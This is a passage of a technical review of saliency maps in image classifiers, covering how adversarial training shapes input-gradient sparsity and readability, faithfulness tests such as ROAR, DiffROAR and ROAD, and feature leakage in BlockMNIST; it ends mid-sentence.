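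| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| L1 penalty, strength 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| L1 penalty, strength 0.05 | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| L1 penalty, strength 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Group penalty, strength 0.10 | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
| Elastic net, strengths 0.01 and 0.05 | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |

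The maps became sparser as the L1 penalty grew stronger, as the derivation predicts. DiffROAR, which measures how well the maps find useful pixels, was highest at the weakest L1 setting and fell almost to the level of standard training at stronger settings.

The group also used the method to make saliency maps match where experts look. Using bird photographs with records of specialists' gaze, they let the attacker perturb mainly the pixels that the specialists had ignored. They changed the pixels that the specialists had looked at in the direction that lowers the loss. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze record rose from 33.42% to 50.62%, while accuracy fell from 67.58% to 64.99%. The maps accurately show the trained network's gradients, but because the training produced their agreement with experts, that agreement is no evidence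 that an ordinary bird classifier relies on the pixels experts look at.

Gong and colleagues added a gradient penalty directly to ordinary training and got maps with no clear structure. This is awkward for the view that adversarial training works by penalising the gradient, because the same penalty should then give similar maps. They blame the difficulty of optimising such an objective, which is plausible because the optimiser has to differentiate the gradient itself. However, they judged the maps by eye, and other groups, including Ross and Doshi-Velez, have obtained cleaner maps by directly penalising the squared L2 norm of the gradient.

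### Which classifier training selects

The first-order argument shows what adversarial training penalises, but not which network it ends up with. Lunk and colleagues proved a result about this for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Their objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(f(X_i),Y_i) + A_\varepsilon(X_i)\right] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

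Here $A_\varepsilon(X_i)$ is the most that an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the score of image $X_i$ if it is in class 0, or lower it if it is in class 1. The last term is weight decay, where $R(\theta)$ is half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases.

This is a variant of adversarial training. If the loss is $|f-y|$ and all scores lie between 0 and 1, the worst loss on an image of class 0 is its ordinary loss plus the largest increase in score the attacker can cause, so the two objectives are the same except for the weight decay. With the usual cross-entropy loss the objectives differ, but the two kinds of training gave similar results in the group's experiments.

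The theorem describes what happens as the number of training images $n$ and the number of hidden units grow without limit while the budget shrinks to zero. The weight decay must shrink in proportion to the budget, so that $\lambda/\varepsilon$ approaches a fixed positive number $\alpha$. The budget also must not shrink too fast. One permitted choice is $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ with as many hidden units as images. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it minimises

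$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data. The second, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight decay penalty that an infinitely wide network computing $f$ could have.

Dividing the objective by $\varepsilon$ shows why accuracy takes priority over the penalties. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, any fixed loss above the minimum grows without bound when divided by $\varepsilon$, while the penalties stay finite. The penalties therefore only choose between equally accurate classifiers.

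The group illustrated this with points in a square. In the central region, labels were assigned by coin toss, so all boundaries there were equally good. Ordinary training produced a convoluted boundary that fit the random labels. L-infinity adversarial training produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where only one coordinate affected the score. L2 adversarial training produced a smooth but roughly diagonal boundary, so both coordinates affected the score.

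The theorem explains how the penalty breaks ties between score functions with the same expected loss, so it explains little when there are no ties. It assumes that data occur everywhere in the region considered. Cross-entropy then has at most one best score function, because averaging two different ones would give a lower expected loss than either. In the limit, the data alone therefore determine the gradient, and the penalty has no further effect on it. The result is most informative for losses such as $|f-y|$, and for data that leave the best score undetermined in some places, as the central square does. With a finite budget and a finite training set, the penalty does trade off against accuracy, but the support for that case comes from the first-order argument and from experiments.

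For those experiments, Lunk and colleagues went beyond two-layer networks. They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per setting, and examined ready-made robust ResNet50s for ImageNet. On both datasets, L-infinity training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of entries below a fixed threshold. Even budgets small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged had this effect. But shrinking every entry by half would also push more of them below a threshold without changing the picture at all. The group therefore also used Hoyer's measure, which ignores overall size:

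$$\text{Hoyer sparsity} = \frac{\sqrt{n}-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where $n$ is here the number of entries in $g$. It is 0 if all the entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. On both datasets it rose with the training budget.

Training the CIFAR-10 networks against L2 attacks instead changed the L1 norm of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity did not rise and even fell as the attack budget grew. Weight decay without any attack had almost no effect on Hoyer sparsity. This is the best evidence for the dual-norm account, because it ties the change in sparsity to the kind of attack rather than to other consequences of robust training.

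The effect can be modest, though. In two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships, the gradients' Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. Gaussian noise of the same size would score about 0.21, so the robust network's gradient was about as sparse as noise and the ordinary network's was less sparse. The ImageNet gradients were not strictly sparse either, since most entries were very small but very few were exactly zero.

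Under the theorem, the preference for a small L1 norm also persists as the budget tends to zero, whereas in the experiments, measured sparsity increases with the budget. The experiments kept the weight decay fixed instead of scaling it with the budget. The penalty $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ predicts the measured trend more directly because its coefficient is the budget.

The multi-class version of the theory concerns the gradient of the correct class's logit. But for a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust networks' maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser and more structured than the standard network's. The group expects its theory to cover such maps for incorrect classes only if the classes overlap sufficiently.

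### Robustness off the manifold

Sparsity does not explain why people can recognise anything in the maps. L2 training does not increase Hoyer sparsity, but Gaziv and colleagues found that L2-trained networks were better than L-infinity-trained ones at steering what people see. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* offers an explanation that does not depend on the attack's norm.

At an image $x$, split the gradient into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the data manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. Now add random noise $u$ to the image, drawn from a bell curve with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The output changes by about $g\cdot u$, with a mean square of $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, the mean square is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Therefore

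$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u)-f(x)\right)^2} \approx \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

and the two sides become equal as $\sigma$ tends to zero. This is the proof of the equivalence mentioned earlier, that a network insensitive to steps off the manifold has a gradient that lies along it.

The equivalence is close to a restatement, so the explanation depends on why robust training should make networks insensitive off the manifold in particular. Neither an attack nor a penalty on the gradient treats these directions differently. The argument is that the training images do. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, a squared penalty separates:

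$$L + \lambda\|g\|^2 = \left(L + \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2\right) + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

A network needs $g_{\text{on}}$ to distinguish the images, so reducing it raises the loss. $g_{\text{off}}$ doesn't lower the loss on any training image, so training can remove it, just as the two-pixel network could lose its weight on a pixel that never varied without changing any answer. If training shrinks the gradient further, it must reduce $g_{\text{on}}$ too, and accuracy should fall.

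To test this, the group trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, a penalty on output changes under noise, randomised smoothing (which here meant training on noisy images) and L2 adversarial training. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it, which gave 128 of the 3,072 directions at each image as on-manifold. They added random perturbations of a fixed size along the manifold or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's outputs changed. To judge how readable the input gradient was, they compared it with a diffusion model's estimate of how to make the image more typical.

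The results fell into three regimes as the training put more weight on robustness:

- With weak robustness, networks were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than on it, and their gradients looked noisy.
- With "Bayes-aligned" robustness, off-manifold sensitivity had fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which had barely changed. Accuracy was still good, and the gradients were most similar to the diffusion model's estimate.
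- With excessive robustness, on-manifold sensitivity fell as well, accuracy dropped steeply and the similarity declined.

The argument predicts this order, which appeared across different training methods, so it is not specific to adversarial training. The measure of readability is open to more doubt. It relies on LPIPS, which compares two images by the activity they cause inside AlexNet. LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of photographs, but that agreement may not extend to gradients. The group also chose the diffusion model's noise level by how good its estimates looked, although they did so before comparing the estimates with any classifier.

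Lying along the manifold would not be enough to make a map useful, because changing the grass behind a gazelle also gives a natural image. The paper therefore distinguishes the signal, which carries information about the label, from the distractor, which does not. For an ideal classifier that knows how common each image is in each class (with all classes equally common),

$$\nabla_x \log p(y\,|\,x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,y) - \sum_j p(j\,|\,x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,j)$$

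If grass is equally likely with every animal, it contributes equally to $\nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,j)$ for every class $j$. These contributions cancel in the loss gradient, just as the same function added to every logit would, so the ideal gradient is zero on the grass.

In a small test, the group placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. Real photographs are harder because their backgrounds often help predict the label. A dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor at all, in which case even an ideal classifier's gradient would not single out the object. The group acknowledges this limit, and also that it has no rigorous proof that robust training makes deep networks insensitive off the manifold.

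### What would separate the two accounts

The table compares the two accounts with the findings so far.

| Finding | Penalty in the dual norm | Insensitivity off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training raises Hoyer sparsity and L2 training does not | predicted | not explained |
| Sparsity keeps rising with the L-infinity budget | predicted | not explained |
| L2-trained networks have recognisable gradients | not explained | predicted |
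| Similarity to the diffusion model's estimate peaks and then falls | not explained | predicted |

The two explanations could both be right about different properties of the maps, but they make incompatible assumptions about the data. The theorem about L1 norms assumes that data fill the whole region, so there are no directions off the manifold. The off-manifold argument depends on such directions, because training can remove the gradient along them without reducing accuracy.

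Their predictions conflict in a simple case. Suppose images have two pixels and all lie on the line through $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, which belong to opposite classes. A linear classifier trained from zero weights against L2 attacks has a gradient proportional to $(2,1)$, which lies along the line. L-infinity training with a budget between 1 and 2 gives the second pixel zero weight, because the attack can change that pixel by more than 1 and so reverse its sign. The gradient is then proportional to $(1,0)$, which is sparser, but a fifth of its squared length is perpendicular to the line.

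One could compare L-infinity-trained and L2-trained networks of equal accuracy by the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. If the L-infinity networks have sparser gradients that point further off it, the attack's norm is shaping the map and pulling the gradient away from the manifold. If both kinds of network have the same small share, the off-manifold account holds whichever attack is used in training, and the norm only affects which of the remaining pixels stand out. Lunk and colleagues compared the two kinds of training but measured only the gradient's sparsity and size. The CIFAR-10 measurements in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* included adversarial training only with L2 attacks.

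### Whether readable gradients bring robustness

A readable gradient map of a single logit does not guarantee that a network is robust. Adding Srinivas and Fleuret's common function $h(x)$ to every logit can put any picture into every logit map while leaving the network exactly as easy to attack. A more useful question is whether training networks to have readable gradients makes them more robust in practice.

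Testing whether cleaner gradients make a network more robust requires care, because training for them alters the gradients that most attacks follow. An attack may fail because the gradient near the image no longer reliably shows which changes would fool the network, even though a perturbation within the budget would still change the answer. The test must also separate the effect of the gradient's appearance from the effect of its size, since small gradients give some protection whatever they look like.

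Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, used saliency maps to perturb the training images. They took each image's map from a separate "teacher" network and moved each pixel by 8/255 in the direction that should lower the correct class's score. Early in training they replaced most of these changes with random ones, then gradually phased the random ones out. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a five-step PGD attack, with maps from the robust teacher that did best at the larger budget.

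| Training | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.71% | 0.28% |
| With random noise | 61.23% | 2.56% |
| With saliency maps from a robust teacher | 63.33% | 3.69% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 77.89% | 61.18% |

Plain noise also accounted for most of the gain at a perturbation budget of 1/255, and at 4/255 the network still failed on nearly every image. With the same kind of map from a standard teacher, accuracy at 1/255 was only 10.87%, far worse than with no maps at all. SmoothGrad maps worked better. On CIFAR-100, even those from a standard teacher raised accuracy at 1/255 to 39.22%, compared with 33.15% for noise, but at 4/255 accuracy was 4.49% with the maps and 3.22% with noise.

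Mangla and colleagues conclude that better saliency maps give more robust networks, but their method never constrains the gradient of the network being trained. It uses saliency maps computed once on another network as attack directions, so it is adversarial training with a weak attack that never adapts. On CIFAR-100, one of their networks learned to resist roughly the perturbations it was trained on. It classified 62.99% of images correctly under perturbations of up to 4/255 made from saliency maps, and 4.22% under PGD with the same limit.

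They also tried using the bounding boxes that come with some datasets as crude saliency maps. This amounts to darkening everything inside the box and brightening everything outside it. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy at 1/255 was 9.79%, compared with 9.45% for noise.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse claim more directly. They trained a network so that the gradient of the correct class's logit pointed in the same direction as a target map, and they penalized the gradient's size. The targets were SmoothGrad or plain gradient maps from an L2 adversarially trained network. In the SmoothGrad targets, they zeroed values close to the map's mean.

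Their controls address the size of the gradients. One was Jacobian regularisation, which shrinks the gradients of all the logits without any target. Another used the same target maps with their pixels randomly shuffled, which destroys the picture but keeps the penalty on size. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD, and all its targets are SmoothGrad maps.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
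|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Shuffled targets | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Targets from a standard network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| The robust network itself | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

At a budget of 4/255, shuffled targets gave about three-fifths of the improvement over standard training, so much of the gain there comes from smaller gradients. At 8/255, shuffled targets gave only about an eighth of the improvement. Jacobian regularisation also produced smaller gradients than the target maps did, but less robustness. When Noack and colleagues shuffled more of the pixels in their MNIST targets, the gradients became smaller but the network became easier to fool, which gradient size alone cannot explain.

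The gains shrank under strong attacks. At four times the L2 budget used to train the robust network, the target-trained network had 7.98% accuracy, compared with 20.44% for the robust network. Every reported attack was a form of PGD, and the published figures are averages over three random restarts. A stricter test would count an attack on an image as successful if any restart fooled the network. It would also include perturbations generated on other networks and attacks that use no gradients.

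Another weakness is that the readable targets came from a robust network, so the new network may have gained its robustness from that network rather than from the targets' readability. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain gradients from the same network. On MNIST, one target-trained network also beat the network that supplied its targets, by 41.22% to 32.07% at an L-infinity budget of 0.25. However, the supplying network had been trained against L2 attacks, not L-infinity ones. On CIFAR-10, targets from standard networks did no better than shuffled ones. Either readability matters, as the group believes, or the targets need information that only a robust network can supply.

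Ganz and colleagues removed the robust network. They trained only on clean images, with the loss

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{t}\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x z_t(x),\; g(x,t)\right)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all classes and $g(x,t)$ is a target gradient showing how to make $x$ look more like class $t$. The simplest targets are differences $r_t - x$, where $r_t$ is a single image of class $t$, the average of its images or the nearest one to $x$. More refined targets come from a diffusion model. The cosine depends only on direction, so the loss puts no direct penalty on the gradient's size.

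They report that networks trained this way were substantially more robust than standard ones across several datasets and architectures, and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. The method did better than adversarial training when data were scarce and when vision transformers were trained from scratch. Networks whose gradients matched the targets more closely were also more robust. These results support the reverse claim more strongly than the other two studies do, because the training used neither a robust teacher nor an attack.

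The simplest targets suggest why it might work. If the gradient of $z_t$ pointed from every image towards one fixed picture $r_t$, the logit would depend only on the distance between $x$ and $r_t$. The network would then compare the image with one stored picture per class, and an attacker would have to move the image noticeably closer to another class's picture to change the answer. A network that matched these targets everywhere would therefore be fairly robust as well as having a readable gradient. But the loss enforces the gradient's direction only at the training images, and a network that matches it there can still change its output abruptly a short distance away.

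Their test of readability is not independent of robustness either. They ran targeted PGD with a large budget and checked whether the image took on features of the target class. A network that a faint pattern of noise can fool will usually fail that test, because the attack can reach the target class without adding visible features of that class.

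## Whether noisy or clean maps show what the network uses

A saliency map is faithful if it marks what the network relies on. People may recognise the object in a map that isn't faithful. For example, a neat outline of a gazelle looks right even if the network identifies the animal by the grass around it. A map of scattered specks may also be faithful, if the network uses faint patterns that people don't recognise.

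Guided backpropagation makes gradient maps much sharper by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU layer on the way back to the image. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, cite a proof that this method partly reconstructs the image and that the resulting map has little to do with the network's decision. They warn that anyone who judges robust networks by how good their gradients look could likewise mistake a clear map for evidence of what the network uses.

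### Maps that barely depend on training

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that a faithful map should pass. The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputes the map after each step. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it cannot explain anything the network learned about how images relate to labels.

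The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM heatmap, hardly changed either. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results, as did a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the image. In maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still visible after the trained weights in several blocks of layers had been replaced with random ones. The signed values of the maps became uncorrelated with the originals almost at once, but the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values (for integrated gradients, this is true when the baseline is black), so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random.

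The architecture can also put recognisable structure into a map. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 elsewhere. Then the gradient of the output is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

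In an even patch of sky, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At the edge of an object, the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it. The plain gradient of this network therefore traces edges even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, gave pictures much like those from some saliency methods. So the outlines in a robust network's map don't by themselves show that training taught the network to use shape.

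Passing the tests is weak evidence that a map is faithful. According to the strongest form of the artefact view, a map shows only random weights left over from before training. Even if that were true, resetting the weights would replace one random pattern with another, so the map would change completely and pass. The tests rule out methods that ignore the trained network, but they give no reason to prefer any of the four views about the plain gradient.

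The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both marked the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Both methods therefore passed this modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer either one.

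### What happens when one removes pixels

A more direct test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. If the network relied on those pixels, its accuracy should fall quickly. Elliott and colleagues used a deletion test of this kind.

Replacing thousands of pixels in a photograph with grey produces an image unlike any in the training set. Accuracy may then drop because the network has lost evidence, or because it responds erratically to such images. The second cause is hard to dismiss for standard networks, since invisible changes to an image can alter their predictions.

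*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to deal with this. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels with grey in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new network is trained on images with grey pixels, so unfamiliarity with them would not explain a drop in accuracy. If accuracy does drop, the removed pixels must have held information about the label that the rest of the image could not replace.

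But retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose a network recognises gazelles by their horns alone, and its map marks only the horns. When the horns are removed from the images, a new network can learn to use the legs and may do just as well, so a perfectly faithful map gets a poor score. The benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone. A map can also score well by marking pixels that the original network ignored, if the retrained network depends on them. And the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, since a gazelle-shaped patch of grey pixels is still recognisable as a gazelle.

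A test without retraining uses the original network, but on altered images unlike those it was trained on. Retraining on the altered images removes that mismatch but produces a different network from the one the maps were made for. The results are most convincing when both tests agree.

### Robustness raises the scores and lowers accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested separately why the gradients of robust networks look better and whether they are more informative. For the first question, they passed adversarial images through a generative network trained on ordinary images and measured how far each reconstruction was from its input. Adversarial images made with robust networks were closer to their reconstructions than those made with standard networks, which suggests that the robust networks' images lay closer to the data manifold.

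For the second question, they trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with L2 and L-infinity attacks of increasing strength. They scored each network's loss gradients with ROAR and with keep-and-retrain, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels instead. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly under ROAR and slowly under keep-and-retrain. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three new networks each time, and subtracted the score of a random ranking.

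Networks trained against stronger attacks mostly scored better on both tests, and scores fell almost steadily as accuracy on clean images rose. The plain gradient of L2-trained networks under keep-and-retrain was the exception to both trends. Gradients from L2 training were comparatively good at finding important pixels, and those from L-infinity training at finding unimportant ones, which fits the sparser maps that L-infinity training produces.

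The results support the view that robust training improves the gradient, but they do not establish Kim and colleagues' claim that the gradient better reflects the network's internal representation. Both tests measure whether a newly trained standard network can use the pixels that a map selects. The robust maps may simply locate the object better, regardless of what each network relies on.

### Comparing the brightest pixels with the dimmest

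Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, set out to test an assumption that most users of saliency maps make, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. ROAR looks only at the top-ranked pixels, so it cannot show whether they matter more than the others. The group therefore introduced DiffROAR, which Gong and colleagues later used on their own networks:

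$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

Here $\text{Acc}(\text{top } k)$ is the accuracy of a new network trained and tested on images that keep only the top-ranked fraction $k$ of their pixels, with the rest set to zero. The second term is the accuracy when the images keep only the bottom-ranked fraction instead. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the dimmest pixels on the map predict the label better than the brightest.

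The group ranked pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit and averaged the score over five runs. They tested fully connected networks on images of house numbers and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They also tested a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes.

| Data | Standard network | Robust networks |
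|---|---|---|
| House numbers | better than random | much better than random |
| Fashion MNIST | about the same as random for most $k$ | better than random |
| CIFAR-10 | worse than random for $k$ below 40% | better than random |
| ImageNet-10 | worse than random for $k$ below 40% | better than random |

The robust networks' scores also rose with the perturbation budget used in training. On house numbers, for one network trained with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 percentage points higher accuracy than the bottom 5%.

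How badly standard networks do depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, keeping 20% of the pixels gave about −5 points for a DenseNet121, 2 for an InceptionV3 and 1 for a VGG11. L-infinity training with a budget of 6/255 raised all three to about 15. These results suggest that standard maps are close to useless for ranking pixels, more than that they systematically point away from the evidence.

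A term shared by all the logits cannot fully explain the negative scores. Such a term, Srinivas and Fleuret's $h(x)$, can distort a logit map but cancels in the loss gradient. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, Shah and colleagues found that the loss gradients of standard networks also scored below zero when $k$ was less than 30%.

Retraining also affects the comparison. Without it, the ResNets showed the same contrast between standard and robust training, but standard fully connected networks now did better than random. The group attributes this inconsistency to the unfamiliar look of the masked images. With retraining on CIFAR-10, replacing the removed pixels with noise instead of zeros did not change the results.

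These findings favour the view that robust training makes the gradient informative. They also support the artefact view's practical conclusion about standard maps, though not necessarily its explanation, because even an ideal classifier can get a negative DiffROAR score. For example, two independent pixels might have means of ±1 and ±0.05 according to the label, and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The best linear weights are $1/1 = 1$ and $0.05/0.01 = 5$, so the map ranks the second pixel first. But the first pixel alone predicts 84% of labels and the second only 69%, so DiffROAR is −15 points. The gradient measures sensitivity exactly, but it ranks the pixels wrongly because the second varies so little that it contributes less to the classifier's output despite its larger weight.

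For the same reason, the negative scores do not contradict the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that PGD perturbations contain patterns that predict labels. A network may be unable to detect a faint pattern spread over many pixels when only a tenth of them are kept and the rest are set to zero. DiffROAR also keeps the original pixel values and uses the gradient only to rank them, so it discards the gradient's signs, which a perturbation depends on. The results do count against the simpler claim that the brightest pixels on a standard map hold the most evidence.

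### Images in which the evidence is known

Nobody knows for certain which pixels in a photograph a network should be using, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a set of images that each consist of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a fixed pattern of lines that is unrelated to the label. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

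Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, which is impossible without using the digit. Blanking out the null block changed almost no predictions. A faithful map should therefore mark the digit and leave the null block dark.

The standard networks' maps marked both blocks, while the robust networks' maps marked only the digit. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. A count of the top-ranked pixels in the null block confirmed the visual result.

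The group suspected that the standard maps were marking places where the digit appears in *other* images, and called this feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the images in which the digit is always on top. The maps of standard networks trained on these images marked the digit and left the null block dark. The null block looked the same as before, so its lines cannot have lit up the first set of maps. The difference was that no image now had a digit at the bottom.

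This makes sense because the gradient measures how much changing each pixel would change the network's score. When a network has learned to look for digits in both places, adding a few strokes of a 1 to the null block will raise its score for "1". The gradient correctly reflects that sensitivity, and an attacker could use it. But a reader who takes the bright pixels as the reason for the network's answer would wrongly conclude that it relied on the lines in the null block. Shah and colleagues also make this point, and call the effect natural in hindsight but misleading in an explanation.

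BlockMNIST gives some support to the view that a standard gradient accurately shows features people overlook, because the marks in the null block come from patterns the network does use, although those patterns are not in the image at hand. The experiment also supports robust training, which in this case removed the misleading marks without lowering accuracy.

The evidence that finite changes explain better is mixed, because the result depends on which change is made. Blanking out the whole null block gave the right answer. The group also tried occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records how the output changes, but on standard networks it marked the null block too. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and two other methods did the same.

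Shah and colleagues also checked whether the poor maps came from leftover random weights. On all four ordinary datasets, gradients before and after standard training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large. They concluded that random starting weights play little part. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the cause that proponents of the artefact view favour most. In a deep network, the gradient combines the first layer's weights in proportions that the later layers set. Training can change those proportions, and so change the gradient completely, while leaving much of the randomness in the first layer.

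### A proof that gradients can mark absent features

Feature leakage does not require a deep network. Suppose an image has ten pixels, one of the first five is 1 or −1, and all the others are 0. The label is the sign of the nonzero pixel. A classifier can get every image right by adding up the first five pixels:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

If the third pixel is the nonzero one, a faithful map should mark only that pixel. But for every image, the gradient is 1 for each of the first five pixels and 0 for the rest, so the map also marks four blank pixels. It leaves the last five pixels, which never carry the label, unmarked.

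A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image. A network with a hidden layer could have a different gradient for each image, but Shah and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units and images made of $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$ blocks contains a pattern whose sign gives the label, and every block contains noise of size less than $1/(10d)$.

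They relied on an earlier result that training such a network, if it converges, leads to a maximum-margin classifier. Such a classifier makes the score of the least certain training example as large as possible for a fixed total size of the weights. The group showed that there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient, at every image, has the same nonzero length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the others. The theorem does not rule out other maximum-margin classifiers with better maps, but when the group trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-pixel images, its gradient also gave equal weight to all five positions.

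An attacker benefits from changing all five pixels. Lowering each by 0.2 reduces a score of 1 to zero, and four-fifths of that reduction comes from the blank pixels. The gradient therefore correctly identifies which pixels to change in an attack, but it is a poor guide to which pixel decided the label.

Robust training can remove the marks on the blank pixels by making the network ignore small values. Shah and colleagues conjecture that it leads to a classifier which, apart from a constant factor, computes

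$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[\max(0,\,3x_i-1) - \max(0,\,-3x_i-1)\right]$$

A pixel has no effect here until its value exceeds a third in either direction. At an image whose third pixel is 1, the gradient is therefore zero everywhere else, and the map marks only that pixel. The attacker now has to change every pixel by 0.4 instead of 0.2. (The conjecture is for budgets close to 0.5, which this classifier would not survive with five positions, so it can only hold for smaller ones.)

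The group could not prove that adversarial training finds this classifier, but in their experiment, the map of a network trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.35 clearly marked only the nonzero pixel. This suggests another reason why robust networks have cleaner maps, besides the attack's norm and the data manifold. A network that must resist many small changes at once cannot also respond to faint traces of a feature wherever it might appear.

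### Sparser maps that score as less stable

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) tests robust training on several properties at once. It compares standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added smoothing block. The block, placed early in the network, blurs each channel of a layer's output, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the unblurred output. This is meant to damp the fine fluctuations that make gradients change abruptly.

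They measured faithfulness with ROAD, a removal test that doesn't require retraining the network. ROAD fills each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours, so that the altered image is less unlike the images the network was trained on. The score is the average drop in performance as the top-ranked pixels are removed. The table shows the plain gradient's results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that all three networks classified correctly, and each network's accuracy on the clean test set.

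| | Standard | Adversarially trained | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to output (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Adversarial training made the map much sparser, but barely more faithful by this measure. On Fashion MNIST the faithfulness score went from 0.22 to 0.21, and on ImageNette it stayed at 0.13. The choice of saliency method affected the score more than adversarial training did. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, integrated gradients scored 0.42, compared with 0.20 for the plain gradient.

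That gap is hard to interpret, because integrated gradients multiplies by the image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps still look like the image when the weights are random. The study also has no score for a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of each drop would have happened if random pixels had been removed.

The instability score needs similar care. If $\phi(x)$ is the map and $z(x)$ the list of logits, it is

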